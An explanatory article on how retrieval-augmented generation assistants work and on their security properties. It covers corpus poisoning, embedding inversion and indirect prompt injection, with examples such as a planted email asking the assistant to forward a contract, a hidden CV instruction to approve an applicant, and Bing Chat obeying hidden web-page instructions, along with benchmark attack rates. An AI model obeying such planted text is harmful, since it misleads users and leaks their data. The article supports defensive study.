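# Retrieval-augmented generation with a shared context window: how it works and which security properties it has

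## How does a RAG assistant turn a question into an answer?

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method of answering questions with a large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Before the model answers, a search component looks up passages in a collection of documents, called the corpus, and the assistant passes these passages to the model along with the question. The answer can then draw on material that was missing from the model's training data, such as a company's travel rules or yesterday's news. The operator can also update the assistant by changing the documents, which is much cheaper than retraining the model.

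*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez et al., 2020) introduced the name RAG for a system that connected a searchable copy of Wikipedia to a text generator. Most current assistants follow roughly the same path, which *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang et al., 2026) divides into six stages: external sources, ingestion and indexing, retrieval and reranking, context assembly, generation, and delivery of the response. Ingestion and indexing usually happen before anyone asks a question.

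### Preparing the documents

Suppose a company loads its staff handbook into an assistant. A parser first extracts plain text from each PDF, Word file or web page. This text can differ from what a person sees on the page. It loses the layout, may leave out pictures, and may include white letters on a white background. According to OpenAI's *Assistants File Search*, the guide to an older interface that the company scheduled for shutdown in August 2026, the tool could not parse images inside documents.

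Next, the system cuts the text into chunks, which it stores and retrieves as units. Developers usually measure chunks in tokens, the units in which a language model reads and writes; a token is often a short word or part of a longer one. Lewis and colleagues cut Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words each. OpenAI's current reference page *Vector Stores* lists a default of 800 tokens per chunk, with an overlap of 400 tokens between neighbours, so the index contains nearly all of a long file twice. The overlap lowers the risk that a cut will separate a rule from its exception. Google's sample configuration for its File Search tool uses chunks of at most 200 tokens and an overlap of at most 20. Short chunks isolate single facts but lose the sentences that explain them, while long chunks include irrelevant material.

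Chunking can separate a passage from important information elsewhere in the document. If the first page states that the document's rules expired last year, a chunk from page nine won't include that warning unless the developer stores it with every chunk. The same is true of the author's name.

An embedding model then converts each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) that represents the text. Developers train embedding models to give texts with similar meanings vectors that are close together. OpenAI's older tool used 256 numbers for each chunk. The system saves each chunk's text and vector in a vector store, a database that can find the stored vectors nearest to a given one. In the service that OpenAI's *Retrieval* describes, developers can also attach up to 16 attributes to a file, such as a date or a region, and use them to restrict searches.

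Deleting the original document does not necessarily remove its text from the assistant. Google deletes the raw uploaded file after 48 hours but keeps the imported data in the File Search store until the developer deletes it or Google retires the embedding model. OpenAI warns that for a short period after a file is removed, search results may still include its content. A company that discovers a false or malicious document therefore has to remove it from the index as well as from the source folder.

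### Finding passages for the question

An employee now asks: "How long do I have to claim my train fare?" The system computes an embedding of the question and compares it with the embeddings of the chunks. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. For a question vector *q* and a chunk vector *d* it is

$$\cos(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}=\frac{\sum_i q_i d_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i q_i^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i d_i^2}}$$

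The value is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If both vectors have length 1, the denominator is 1, so the value equals the sum of the products. Lewis and colleagues ranked passages by this sum without dividing by the lengths.

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but three are enough to show the calculation. Suppose the question has the vector (0.8, 0.6, 0) and the store holds three chunks, each with a vector of length 1.

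| Chunk | Text | Vector | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Staff must submit travel claims within 30 days of the journey. | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 + 0 × 0 = 0.96 |
| B | Finance pays approved claims with the next monthly salary. | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.64 |
| C | Visitors to the head office must sign in at reception. | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0.8 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.36 |

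Top-k retrieval returns the *k* chunks with the highest similarity. With *k* = 2, the system retrieves A and B and leaves C in the store. Chunk A answers the question. Chunk B only concerns the same subject, but the system retrieves it because *k* is 2. A developer can exclude weak matches by setting a minimum score, but the default minimum in OpenAI's older tool was 0. A new chunk with a similarity of 0.7 would replace B regardless of who wrote it or whether it was true, because the formula measures only similarity.

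OpenAI illustrates the advantage of semantic search over keyword search with the query "When did we go to the moon?" A sentence about the first lunar landing in July 1969 shares no words with the query but has a cosine similarity of 65%. A sentence about eating a moon cake shares the most words with the query but scores only 28%. Keyword search is still useful for names and product codes, so many systems run both kinds of search and merge the rankings. OpenAI merges them with reciprocal rank fusion, which scores each chunk by its position in each ranking, and developers can set how much each ranking counts.

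Comparing a question with every vector is slow when a store holds millions of them. Lewis and colleagues therefore used an approximate index, a graph that links each vector to some of its neighbours, so that the search can move step by step towards the vectors closest to the question. This is faster, but it occasionally misses a chunk that belongs in the top *k*.

Many products add steps before and after the search. Before it, the system may rewrite the question. In one of OpenAI's examples, "I'd like to know the height of the main office building" becomes "primary office building height". After the search, a reranker scores the candidates again, often with a model that reads the question and a candidate together. This is more accurate than comparing their separately computed vectors, but it takes more computation, so developers apply it only to a shortlist.

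A RAG assistant can also start with a Boolean query instead of a vector search. SJSU Library's *How It Works* describes this approach in San José State University's research assistant. A language model turns the question into several variants joined by "OR" and sends this query to a library index. Only then does the assistant use embeddings, to rerank up to 30 results. The model writes its summary from the abstracts and catalogue data of the top five.

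### Assembling the context and writing the answer

The next step, context assembly, joins the developer's instructions, the retrieved chunks and the question into a single text. For the employee's question it might look like this:

> You answer employees' questions about company rules. Use only the passages below and name the file you rely on. If the passages do not contain the answer, say so.
>
> Passage 1, from travel-rules.pdf: Staff must submit travel claims within 30 days of the journey.
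>
> Passage 2, from payroll-faq.docx: Finance pays approved claims with the next monthly salary.
>
> Question: How long do I have to claim my train fare?

The model receives this text as one sequence of tokens, the context window, which has a maximum length. Chunk C is not in it and has no effect on the answer. Earlier messages and attached files take up room in the same window, so Langdock's *File limit*, an advice page for users of the German company's AI platform, recommends attaching only the files one needs. OpenAI's older tool added at most 20 chunks by default and, with most models, limited them to 16,000 tokens in total, which is 20 chunks of 800 tokens each. Commercial systems put special markers between the parts of the sequence, but the markers are also tokens in it.

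From this text the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The assistant picks one, appends it to the sequence, and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. If *c* stands for the assembled text and *y*₁ to *y*ₙ for the tokens of the answer, the probability of the whole answer is

$$p(y\mid c)=\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i\mid c,\,y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})$$

The instructions, passages and question all enter this formula together as *c*. Any of them can affect any word of the answer, and the model does not reliably distinguish instructions from text that should only supply information.

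The application then displays the answer, ideally "Within 30 days of the journey (travel-rules.pdf)". To produce references, the developer can tell the model to write a marker after each statement that is based on a retrieved item. OpenAI's *Citation formatting* gives sample instructions for this, including a request for line numbers. The application then replaces the markers with file names or links. Because the model generates these references, they can be wrong like the rest of its output, and even a correct one shows only where a passage came from.

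Many chat applications also interpret the answer as Markdown, a simple notation for formatted text. A web address in the answer becomes a clickable link, and an image address makes the user's browser fetch the image without a click. That fetch sends a request to the server named in the address, so displaying the answer can have effects outside the conversation.

### How the 2020 design differed

Lewis and colleagues also joined question and passage into one text, but they did so for each passage separately. Their generator, BART, a model with 400 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), read the question with the first passage, then the question with the second, and so on. The system combined the results outside the model. In the variant that they named RAG-Sequence, the probability of an answer *y* to a question *x* is

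$$p(y\mid x)\approx\sum_{z\,\in\,\text{top-}k} p_\eta(z\mid x)\;p_\theta(y\mid x,z)$$

Here *z* is a passage, the first factor is the weight the retriever assigns to it, and the second is the probability the generator assigns to the answer with only that passage as context. The weights grow exponentially with the similarity score. In the example, scores of 0.96 for chunk A and 0.64 for chunk B give weights of about 0.58 and 0.42. Suppose the generator assigns "30 days" a probability of 0.9 with A as context and 0.1 with B. The combined probability is 0.58 × 0.9 + 0.42 × 0.1, or about 0.56.

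In this design, passage B can contribute at most 0.42 to the probability of any answer, whatever its text, and it cannot change how the generator processes passage A. A shared context window removes both limits, but it lets the model compare and combine passages, for instance the deadline in A with the payment date in B. Lewis and colleagues had a second variant for such cases, RAG-Token, which mixes the passages anew at every token of the answer but still processes them one at a time.

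The method attracted interest because it outperformed other systems in their tests. On Natural Questions, a standard set of test questions, RAG-Sequence matched the reference answer exactly 44.5% of the time. T5-11B, a model of 11 billion parameters that answered using only what it had learned in training, reached 34.5%, and an earlier system that copied its answers from retrieved passages reached 41.5%. When none of the retrieved passages contained the answer, RAG was still right 11.8% of the time, because the generator could use what it had learned in training. The passages therefore strongly influence a RAG answer but do not fully determine it.

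### What assistants search in 2026

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work, covers most of the current uses in one product. According to Microsoft's *What information does Copilot use to answer my prompt*, it draws on work data such as emails, files, chats and meetings, the public web, and content that the user attaches. When an employee enters a prompt, Copilot searches an index of the company's data and sends what Microsoft calls a "modified prompt" to the language model. The index covers the whole organisation, but a search returns only content that the employee already has permission to open. New documents on shared SharePoint sites are added to the index daily, and changes to documents already in the index are added immediately. Companies can also add data from outside Microsoft's products through connectors. ChatGPT has a comparable function for businesses that draws on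 connected apps, and administrators manage which sources are available, according to OpenAI's *Company knowledge in ChatGPT Business, Enterprise, and Edu*.

In many of these products, the model now starts the search, whereas the 2020 system retrieved passages for every question. With the tool described in OpenAI's *File search*, the model decides whether to search. With the one in *File Search*, from the German AI company Aleph Alpha, a single turn may involve one search, several, or none. OpenAI's older tool could also break a complex question into several searches and run them in parallel. When searches run one after another, the passages from the first are already in the context window when the model writes the second query, so a retrieved document can influence which documents the assistant looks for next.

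Context windows have grown a great deal since 2020, and developers now give the model small document collections in full but still use retrieval for larger ones. According to OpenAI's *Optimizing file uploads in ChatGPT Enterprise*, ChatGPT Enterprise places up to 110,000 tokens from uploaded documents directly in the context window. It also sends all of the text to a private vector store and retrieves further chunks when the user asks a question. Claude, Anthropic's assistant, switches to retrieval when the documents in a project approach the context window's limit. According to Anthropic's *Retrieval augmented generation (RAG) for projects*, this switch expands the project's capacity up to tenfold.

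Longer context windows are unlikely to replace retrieval soon, because files and collections can be much larger than the window. OpenAI's *Uploading files and audio to ChatGPT* gives a limit of 2 million tokens for a single text file, about 18 times the 110,000 tokens that ChatGPT Enterprise places directly in the window. A vector store created through OpenAI's older interface since November 2025 can hold 100 million files. Longer windows have mainly raised the amount of text at which retrieval begins. The choice between retrieving chunks and including a whole document matters less for security than it may seem, since a document included in full reaches the model in the same sequence as a retrieved chunk, without having to rank in the top *k*.

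### Who can write to the corpus

Because retrieved text enters the context window, anyone who can add to the corpus can supply text that the model reads. Xu and colleagues stress that an attacker can do this without tampering with the model or the user's prompt. In 42 of the 64 attack studies they classify, the attacker starts by placing malicious content in the corpus before retrieval. This count reflects what researchers study, so it doesn't show how often such attacks happen in practice.

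Who has this ability depends on the kind of corpus, and the people with an account are rarely the only ones.

| Corpus | Who writes to it directly | Whose text can also end up there |
|---|---|---|
| Handbook, internal wiki, shared drive | Staff with editing rights | Suppliers, applicants and others whose files staff save |
| Support tickets, reviews, contact forms | Customers | Anyone who can open an account or fill in the form |
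| Mailbox and calendar | The owner and colleagues | Anyone who can send an email or an invitation |
| Uploaded documents | The user | Whoever wrote the file that the user uploads |
| Public web | Anyone with a website | Anyone who can comment on or edit a page that belongs to someone else |

The safest source is a handbook that two people in the personnel department maintain and write themselves. The sender of an email needs no account with the company, and nobody has to approve the message before the assistant can search it. A spam filter may remove some messages, but it looks for fraud and malicious software, and a polite paragraph of false information may resemble neither. Users have some control over uploaded files because they choose them, but few people read an eighty-page contract before asking an assistant to summarise it.

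Many assistants search several of these sources for one answer. When an employee lets Copilot use work data, it can draw on mail, internal files and web pages together, so a paragraph from an unknown sender can end up in the same context window as a confidential document.

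## What would it mean for a RAG assistant to be secure?

Whether an assistant is secure depends on a policy that sets out who may read which document, whose statements the assistant should treat as authoritative on a question, and what it may do without asking. Computer security traditionally sorts violations of such a policy into failures of integrity, availability and confidentiality, and Xu and colleagues do the same for RAG. An assistant that serves many people from one corpus also needs authorisation, because it can use a document to help someone who isn't allowed to open it, even without quoting it.

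### Four properties

An assistant has integrity if untrusted passages cannot control its answers or actions. Suppose a supplier's email contains the sentence "Staff must submit travel claims within ten days", and the assistant gives an employee that deadline instead of the 30 days in the handbook. The sentence is a planted passage, which is text that an attacker has put where the assistant may retrieve it. Corpus poisoning means adding or changing passages so that the assistant gives wrong answers or none. A planted passage can also contain an instruction, such as a request to forward the employee's last message. An indirect prompt injection occurs when the model follows such an instruction in content that it reads on behalf of a user who did not write it.

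Availability means that untrusted passages cannot make the assistant refuse legitimate questions. A planted passage might, for instance, lead the model to treat every question about expenses as forbidden. This property also rules out achieving the others by refusing everything, which would keep the assistant from ever leaking a document or repeating a lie.

Confidentiality means that protected content leaves the corpus only as the policy allows. A hospital's policy might let the assistant use patient records to count prescriptions but forbid it to name a patient. Sometimes even the existence of a document is secret. An attacker who learns that a clinic's corpus includes someone's record learns that the person is a patient there. Finding out whether a given document is in the corpus is called membership inference. Users' questions can be sensitive too, and *SoK* (Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues,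 2026), a review of 72 papers on privacy in RAG, lists them as a source of leaks.

Authorisation means that each user's answer draws only on documents that user may read. *AgentSecBench* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) sets the boundary at the records that the policy allows for the person asking, which may be far fewer than the index can reach. If an employee asks about bonuses and the assistant answers "probably none this year" because it retrieved a board paper the employee may not read, authorisation has failed. The finance director may read that paper, but if a planted instruction makes the assistant send it to an outside server while the director is using it, confidentiality has failed even though authorisation has not. Sending private data to a place the attacker can read is called exfiltration.

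### Why strict non-interference asks too much

The strictest definition of integrity is non-interference. *PerMIT* (2026), a work on the memory of AI agents, traces the idea to Goguen and Meseguer, who published it in 1982. Applied to RAG, it requires that if two corpora differ only in their untrusted passages, the protected outcome is the same. Let *T* be the trusted documents, *U* and *U′* two sets of untrusted ones, *q* a question, *Y* the assistant's output and *f*(*Y*) the part of the output that needs protection. For every question and every value *v*,

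$$\Pr[f(Y)=v\mid q,T,U]=\Pr[f(Y)=v\mid q,T,U']$$

If *f*(*Y*) is the whole answer, no useful assistant meets this condition. An employee who asks "When will the supplier deliver?" wants the day given in the supplier's email, so the answer has to depend on that email even though it is untrusted.

The condition can hold for a narrower outcome, such as whether the assistant sends a message. It can also hold for some questions. For example, if the operator restricts searches about travel rules to the handbook, no email can change the deadline the assistant gives. A proof is sometimes possible for a program that lets a model call tools repeatedly. According to *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a system named FIDES comes with a non-interference theorem for one specific loop of this kind.

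Alpay and Alpay relax the condition for text that the assistant has to use. Let *O* be the attacker's text and *O*₀ a harmless text, *L* the information that the policy allows the assistant to take from a text, and Bad(*Y*) = 1 if the output breaks the policy. The requirement is that

$$\bigl|\Pr[\mathrm{Bad}(Y)=1\mid O]-\Pr[\mathrm{Bad}(Y)=1\mid O_0]\bigr|\le\varepsilon\quad\text{whenever } L(O)=L(O_0)$$

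Suppose two emails both give Tuesday as the delivery date, but one also contains a request that the assistant forward a contract. The assistant may report "Tuesday" in both cases, but the probability that it forwards the contract must not differ between them by more than the small number *ε*.

Someone still has to write down *L* and Bad for each task. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) avoids this by comparing the assistant with a reference version that follows the same plan under the same controls, but whose model never obeys untrusted content. An assistant is "relatively secure" if the reference has every leak that it has. Dongol's example is a calendar assistant that replies to emailed meeting requests with the owner's free times, whoever sends them. Non-interference forbids this, because what a stranger receives depends on private data. The relative definition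 allows it, even if the stranger writes "send your calendar" instead of making a proper request, because a proper request would have produced the same reply. The assistant is not relatively secure if an injected instruction makes it send a password reset code that the reference never sends.

Dongol's framework covers only leaks, and it requires a plan fixed before the model reads anything untrusted. That excludes assistants in which the model chooses every tool call as it goes. A control that blocks all calls also passes the test, so an operator has to check usefulness separately. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) extends the comparison to integrity. In one of its cases, a defence stops every injected payment to an account that is not on a list, but does not stop a second payment to a biller on the list.

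False information is harder to exclude than instructions. If a planted email gives the wrong delivery date, it differs from the harmless email in the very information that the assistant may use, so Alpay and Alpay's condition does not apply. A reference model that obeys no instructions would presumably repeat the wrong date as well. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) proposes that a decision should depend only on the task-relevant content of untrusted data, but a false date is task-relevant. The operator therefore has to decide which sources the assistant may rely on for which facts, or assume that most sources are honest. Certified robustness, which takes the second approach, is a proof that the answer stays correct if at most a stated number of retrieved passages are malicious.

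An experiment can show that a system lacks one of these properties, but it can rarely show that the system has it. Most experiments measure an attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attacker reaches a stated goal. Alpay and Alpay put a unique marker string in the forbidden text, count how often it appears in the output, and subtract the rate in matched trials without an attack. Finding the marker proves a violation, but not finding it is much weaker evidence of security, because the model may have paraphrased the secret or a different attack might have worked. The most informative test uses an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the attack against it. Xu and colleagues found that few studies of defences report such a test.

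### What the attacker can do

Each property can hold against one attacker and fail against another, so a claim of security has to name the access it assumes.

| Attacker's access | What it allows | Properties mainly at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Writing to the corpus | Planting passages, for instance by email, and waiting for a question that retrieves them | Integrity and availability; also confidentiality if a planted instruction causes exfiltration |
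| Only asking questions | Sending many queries and comparing the answers | Confidentiality and authorisation |
| A copy of the stored vectors | Reconstructing texts from their embeddings (embedding inversion), without using the assistant | Confidentiality |
| Control over the retriever | Making the search favour chosen passages, for instance when a trigger word appears in the question | Integrity and availability |

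When an attacker writes to the corpus, the victim is usually the person asking the question. Logging or limiting queries may help against an attacker who only asks questions. An attacker could also tamper with the retriever without breaking into the company, by publishing an embedding model with hidden behaviour and waiting for developers to download it. One person can have several kinds of access. For example, an employee can normally both edit a shared file and question the assistant about it.

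In *RAG Security and Privacy* (2025), Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues proposed what they believed to be the first formal threat model for RAG. They classify attackers by their access to the system and their prior knowledge. An "observer" can only send queries and read answers, while an "insider" can inspect the retriever, the embeddings or the model. Either can be "aware", with some prior knowledge of the documents or the training data, or "unaware". Someone with stolen embeddings therefore counts as an insider. The classification doesn't cover whether an attacker has permission to write to the corpus, although the paper's definition of poisoning depends on it.

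That definition states that an attack succeeds if the retriever returns at least one poisoned document. With *q*\* as the question under attack, *D* as the original corpus and *P* as the planted documents, success means

$$R(q^*,\,D\cup P)\cap P\neq\varnothing$$

Most poisoning attacks need the planted chunk to be retrieved, but retrieval alone is not enough to change an answer. In the earlier train fare example, a planted chunk with a similarity of 0.7 would displace chunk B and count as a successful attack, but the model could still get the correct deadline from chunk A. Counting retrievals as successes can therefore give a much higher success rate than checking the answers.

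Arzanipour and colleagues use a game to define protection against membership inference. A referee tosses a coin to decide whether a document *d*\* will be in the corpus. The attacker submits a question, receives the answer and *d*\*, and guesses whether *d*\* is in the corpus. The assistant protects membership if no efficient attacker can guess right with a probability noticeably different from one half. The game as written understates the threat, because the attacker asks only one question and chooses it before seeing *d*\*. A real attacker would ask several questions and choose them to suit the document.

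The paper also defines a leak as an answer that repeats sensitive text word for word, which misses paraphrases. The definition doesn't depend on who is asking, so showing a manager a passage from her own confidential file would count as a leak. The model doesn't define availability or authorisation. *A Security Meta-Model for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Nouyep, Salva and Puys, 2026) describes this model as covering only confidentiality. That is slightly too narrow, because the model also covers poisoning, which is an attack on integrity, but its definitions of confidentiality are more developed.

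### Known targets and aggregate effects

Xu and colleagues distinguish between fixed and aggregate targets. An attacker who wants to change the answer to one question, such as "How long do I have to claim my train fare?", has a fixed target and can write a passage to match it. A company that wants to look good in every answer about its products has an aggregate target and does not know what people will ask. Attacks on secrets can also have either kind of target. Testing whether one named contract is in the corpus has a fixed target, while extracting as much unknown text as possible through repeated questions has an aggregate one.

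*GASLITEing the Retrieval* (2024), a study of attacks on embedding-based search, divides attackers by what they know about future questions. An attacker who "Knows All" has the exact questions, one who "Knows What" has only a topic and some sample questions, and one who "Knows Nothing" has neither. Sample questions are easy to get because a language model can write them, and in the study the attack occasionally worked about as well with these as with real ones.

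Aggregate attacks need different tests. If planted passages change 5% of ten thousand answers about a product, the attacker has altered 500 answers, but a tester who asks one question will usually see nothing wrong. In the survey by Xu and colleagues, 31 of 64 attack studies have aggregate targets, compared with 2 of 56 defence studies and 1 of 15 evaluation studies. Many of the other 54 defences might also work against aggregate attacks, but their main experiments did not test this.

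### Where researchers have looked

Xu and colleagues group attacks by the point in the pipeline where the attacker first acts, and match each of these "surfaces" with a defence layer at the same point.

| Attack surface | Attack studies | Matching defence layer | Defence studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning the corpus before retrieval | 42 | Checking the origin of documents, tracing and removing bad ones | 4 |
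| Manipulating the query, the ranking or the retriever | 5 | Filtering or weighting candidates during retrieval | 12 |
| Exploiting retrieved text in the context window | 1 | Isolating passages and making generation more robust | 21 |
| Extracting private knowledge | 16 | Access control and privacy protection | 19 |

The first row shows the largest imbalance. Most attacks, 38 in all, target the corpus, but few defences protect it at the point of entry. Most of the 33 defences in the two middle rows are meant to limit the effect of planted or misleading passages at a later stage, while a few protect confidential text instead. Many of the defences against planted passages rely on those passages looking abnormal, but fluent ones may not.

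The third row contains only one attack study because of how Xu and colleagues count. A planted document that carries instructions exploits the context window, but they count it in the first row because the attacker first acts by adding it to the corpus. They name five studies of such attacks. The third row also omits a major benchmark of indirect prompt injection because they classify it as an evaluation.

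The totals also depend on how the team chose its studies. The search returned 17,256 records, and 552 were eligible after the team removed duplicates and a language model screened the rest in two rounds. Experts then picked 132, favouring work that added a new mechanism, setting or finding, and the team added three more by following citations. Ten papers on nearly the same attack could therefore count as one. Xu and colleagues present the figures as structural patterns, not exact measurements of the field.

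Nouyep and colleagues independently selected 43 publications, of which 31 are about attacks and 9 about defences. Attacks make up 72% of their selection but 47% of the larger survey, so the overall balance between attack and defence research is uncertain. Poisoning is the largest group of attacks in both reviews. Nouyep and colleagues also sorted 41 risks by the property they affect: 20 concern integrity, 17 confidentiality and only 1 availability, while 3 concern several. They suspect that some attacks on the answer itself receive little attention because researchers regard them as less novel than poisoning.

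Risk depends on how likely an attack is and how much damage it would do, so none of these counts measures it. One easy attack on a widely used product can matter more than forty that require knowledge few attackers have. Risk also varies with the deployment. Nouyep and colleagues adjust their catalogue for six features of a system, including who supplies the documents and where the model runs. When all documents come from inside the organisation, four poisoning risks become less likely. When an outside cloud provider runs the model, three confidentiality risks become more serious. For a publicly accessible shop search that handles images and accepts documents from open sources, 40 of the 41 risks apply. The method labels risks without estimating probabilities, and its designers have not yet validated it on systems in use.

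## Why does the model not reliably separate retrieved text from instructions?

The software that assembles the context window fetches the passages and adds the developer's instructions, so it can track where each part came from. The model receives only the resulting text. Whether it follows a sentence or just uses it as information depends on patterns it learned in training, and an attacker can write text that fits those patterns.

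### One sequence without a parser

Developers try to preserve the origin of each part of the context with markers. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes how these markers divide the sequence into roles, such as system for the developer's instructions, user for the person asking, and tool for outside material such as web pages. System text should take precedence over user text, and the model should use tool text to inform its answer without following instructions in it. The application inserts the markers, and users normally cannot. Some RAG applications don't use the tool role and instead paste the retrieved passages into the same message as the question.

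A marker works only through its effect on the model's calculations. The model turns every token, including the markers, into a vector and revises these vectors layer by layer. In a standard attention layer, it computes for the token at position *i* a weighted sum over that token and all earlier ones:

$$o_i=\sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad \alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m\le i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

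Here *v*ⱼ is the content that token *j* contributes. Its weight depends on how well a vector *q*ᵢ, computed from token *i*, matches a vector *k*ⱼ, computed from token *j*. Each of these two vectors has *d* entries. The weights are always positive and add up to 1. The formula has no term for the author of a token, so a sentence from a supplier's email is processed in the same way as a sentence from the developer. A marker can change the vectors of the text that follows it, and training can make some weights very small, but nothing guarantees either effect for a particular passage.

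An instruction planted in a retrieved passage reaches the answer through the same attention-weighted sums as a fact the user needs, such as the 30-day deadline for travel claims. Blocking attention to the passages would stop the instruction from affecting the answer, but the model could then no longer read the deadline.

The tendency to follow instructions also comes from training. Ye and colleagues recall that a language model without roles might respond to "What is 1+1?" with "What is 2+2?", because that is a plausible continuation. Developers then trained models on requests and suitable responses until an answer became the more probable continuation. They can also train a model to disregard requests in tool text, which makes it less likely to comply with them. But a language model has no equivalent of a conventional program's parser, which sorts input into commands and values by fixed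 rules, so only the model's learned probabilities can keep a retrieved request from taking effect.

### Why the comparison with databases misleads

The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, explains that he named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack on databases. SQL is a language for sending commands to a database. Suppose a web page asks for a surname, and its program pastes the entry into an SQL command that looks up travel claims. A visitor who enters a fragment of SQL instead of a name can change the command and perhaps read everyone's claims.

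A parameterised query prevents this. The program sends the database a command with a gap in it, roughly "find the claims of the person named ___", and supplies the surname separately. The database parses the command without using the surname, then only compares the surname with the names in its table. If the visitor enters a complete SQL command, the database searches for a person whose name matches that text.

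In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, its technical director for platforms research, David C, argues that prompt injection probably has no cure like the one for SQL injection. A database handles commands and values differently, so a developer can enforce the separation, but a language model has "only ever 'next token'". In one of the post's examples, a candidate hides a sentence in a CV that tells a recruitment system to approve the application. Filters, training and special markers can make this less likely to work, but they add a distinction between instructions and data that the underlying technology lacks.

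Willison and David C largely agree that the cause is an application mixing trusted and untrusted text. David C objects to what developers conclude from the comparison with SQL injection, and prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using its special privileges on the outsider's behalf. A company that accepts this description will assume that some injections succeed and limit what the assistant can do when one does. According to David C, SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites used databases without protection, and it took a decade of breaches to establish safer defaults. He warns of a similar wave as companies build language models into most of their applications.

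*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) goes further and claims to prove that models of the current kind cannot prevent prompt injection perfectly. The argument has three parts:

- The model cannot reliably recover a text's origin from a representation that all texts share.
- Untrusted text takes part, through attention, in the calculations that control what the model does.
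- A finite amount of training cannot cover the unlimited number of ways to express the same request.

Even if the proof is correct, it is only about perfect prevention. It does not establish whether attacks succeed once in three attempts or once in a million, and that difference matters greatly to a company.

### From demonstrations to attack rates

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the concept of indirect prompt injection. They tested it on Bing Chat, then Microsoft's search assistant, on the code-completion tool GitHub Copilot, and on mock assistants they built with OpenAI's models. In the Bing tests, they put instructions in a hidden part of a web page and opened the page with the assistant's sidebar switched on. The assistant followed the instructions and usually kept following them for the rest of the conversation. Bing Chat blocked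 some prompts when a user typed them but followed them when they came from the page.

The results for Copilot were weaker. Planted comments could influence its suggestions, but they had much less effect in larger applications. Greshake and colleagues gave examples without success rates, so they showed that the attack was possible but not how often it worked.

Yi, Kiciman and colleagues (2023) measured such rates for 25 models in *Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models*. The five tasks in their benchmark, BIPIA, are answering questions about emails, web pages, tables and program code, and summarising texts. BIPIA contains 250 attacker goals, five for each of 50 types of attack, and places the malicious instruction at the beginning, middle or end of the external text.

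| Attack success rate | Email | Web | Tables | Summaries | Code | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 15.2% | 27.9% | 34.7% | 39.2% | 28.6% | 31.0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 16.3% | 23.5% | 22.6% | 36.6% | 28.4% | 26.2% |
| Average of 25 models | 7.3% | 6.2% | 7.7% | 19.7% | 24.1% | 11.8% |

More capable models tended to be more vulnerable, with a correlation of 0.64 between a model's rating on a public leaderboard and its overall attack success rate. Weaker models were not necessarily better at separating instructions from data, because a model that has trouble following instructions will also fail to follow malicious ones.

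The position of the text also mattered, with injections working best at the end of the external content. Yi and colleagues suspect this is because models had mostly seen instructions at the end of their training examples. They offer a related explanation for the high rates in summarisation, where the prompt did not end with a question from the user. Position would make no difference if the models applied a strict rule about whose instructions to follow. All 25 models date from 2023 or earlier, so the percentages can't be used to estimate how often an attack works on a current assistant.

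### How to measure separation

An attack can also fail because the model recognises a request as harmful, which is different from recognising that it came from the wrong source. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, therefore used harmless requests. They treat a model *g* as a function with two inputs, one for instructions and one for data. Let *s* be the task, *d* the data, and *x* an additional request, which they call a probe. The separation score is the expected difference between the model's outputs when the probe is in the data and when it is among the instructions:

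$$\mathrm{sep}_p(g)=\mathbb{E}_{(s,d,x)\sim p}\;\mathcal{D}\bigl(g(s,\,x+d),\;g(s+x,\,d)\bigr)$$

Here *p* is the distribution of test cases, and 𝒟 measures how far apart two output distributions are. A model that simply joined its two inputs would receive the same text in both cases and score 0.

Nobody can compute 𝒟 over all possible outputs, so Zverev and colleagues check the output for a word that shows the model has answered a probe. In one test, the model has to judge whether a text about a product launch is positive or negative, and the probe asks for the name for a group of crows. If "murder" appears in the output, the model has answered the probe. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 probes when they are among the instructions, and 60 of those 80 when they are in the data. It ignored 20 of the 80, so its score is 25%. Probes that the model cannot answer in either position do not count,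 which removes the advantage that weak models have in BIPIA.

Nine models from 2023 and 2024 scored between 13.3% and 73.2% on 9,160 test items. GPT-4 scored 20.8%. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, scored highest, but it answered only 36.7% of the probes even when they were among the instructions. Zverev and colleagues suspect that larger models score lower because they are better at doing two tasks at once.

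The test was strict because it put the data in the user's message, and developers train models to follow what users write. With a prompt that clearly labelled the data, GPT-4's score rose to 95.3%, although GPT-4 had also helped write the test items. The low scores therefore show that these models did not separate data from instructions by default, but not that they were unable to do so.

### How models represent the source of a text

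Newer studies look in the model's internal vectors for information about where a text came from. Ye and colleagues wrapped the same passages of ordinary web text in the markers of each of five roles. They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from the vectors which markers surrounded a token. Because only the markers differed, the probe could learn only their effect.

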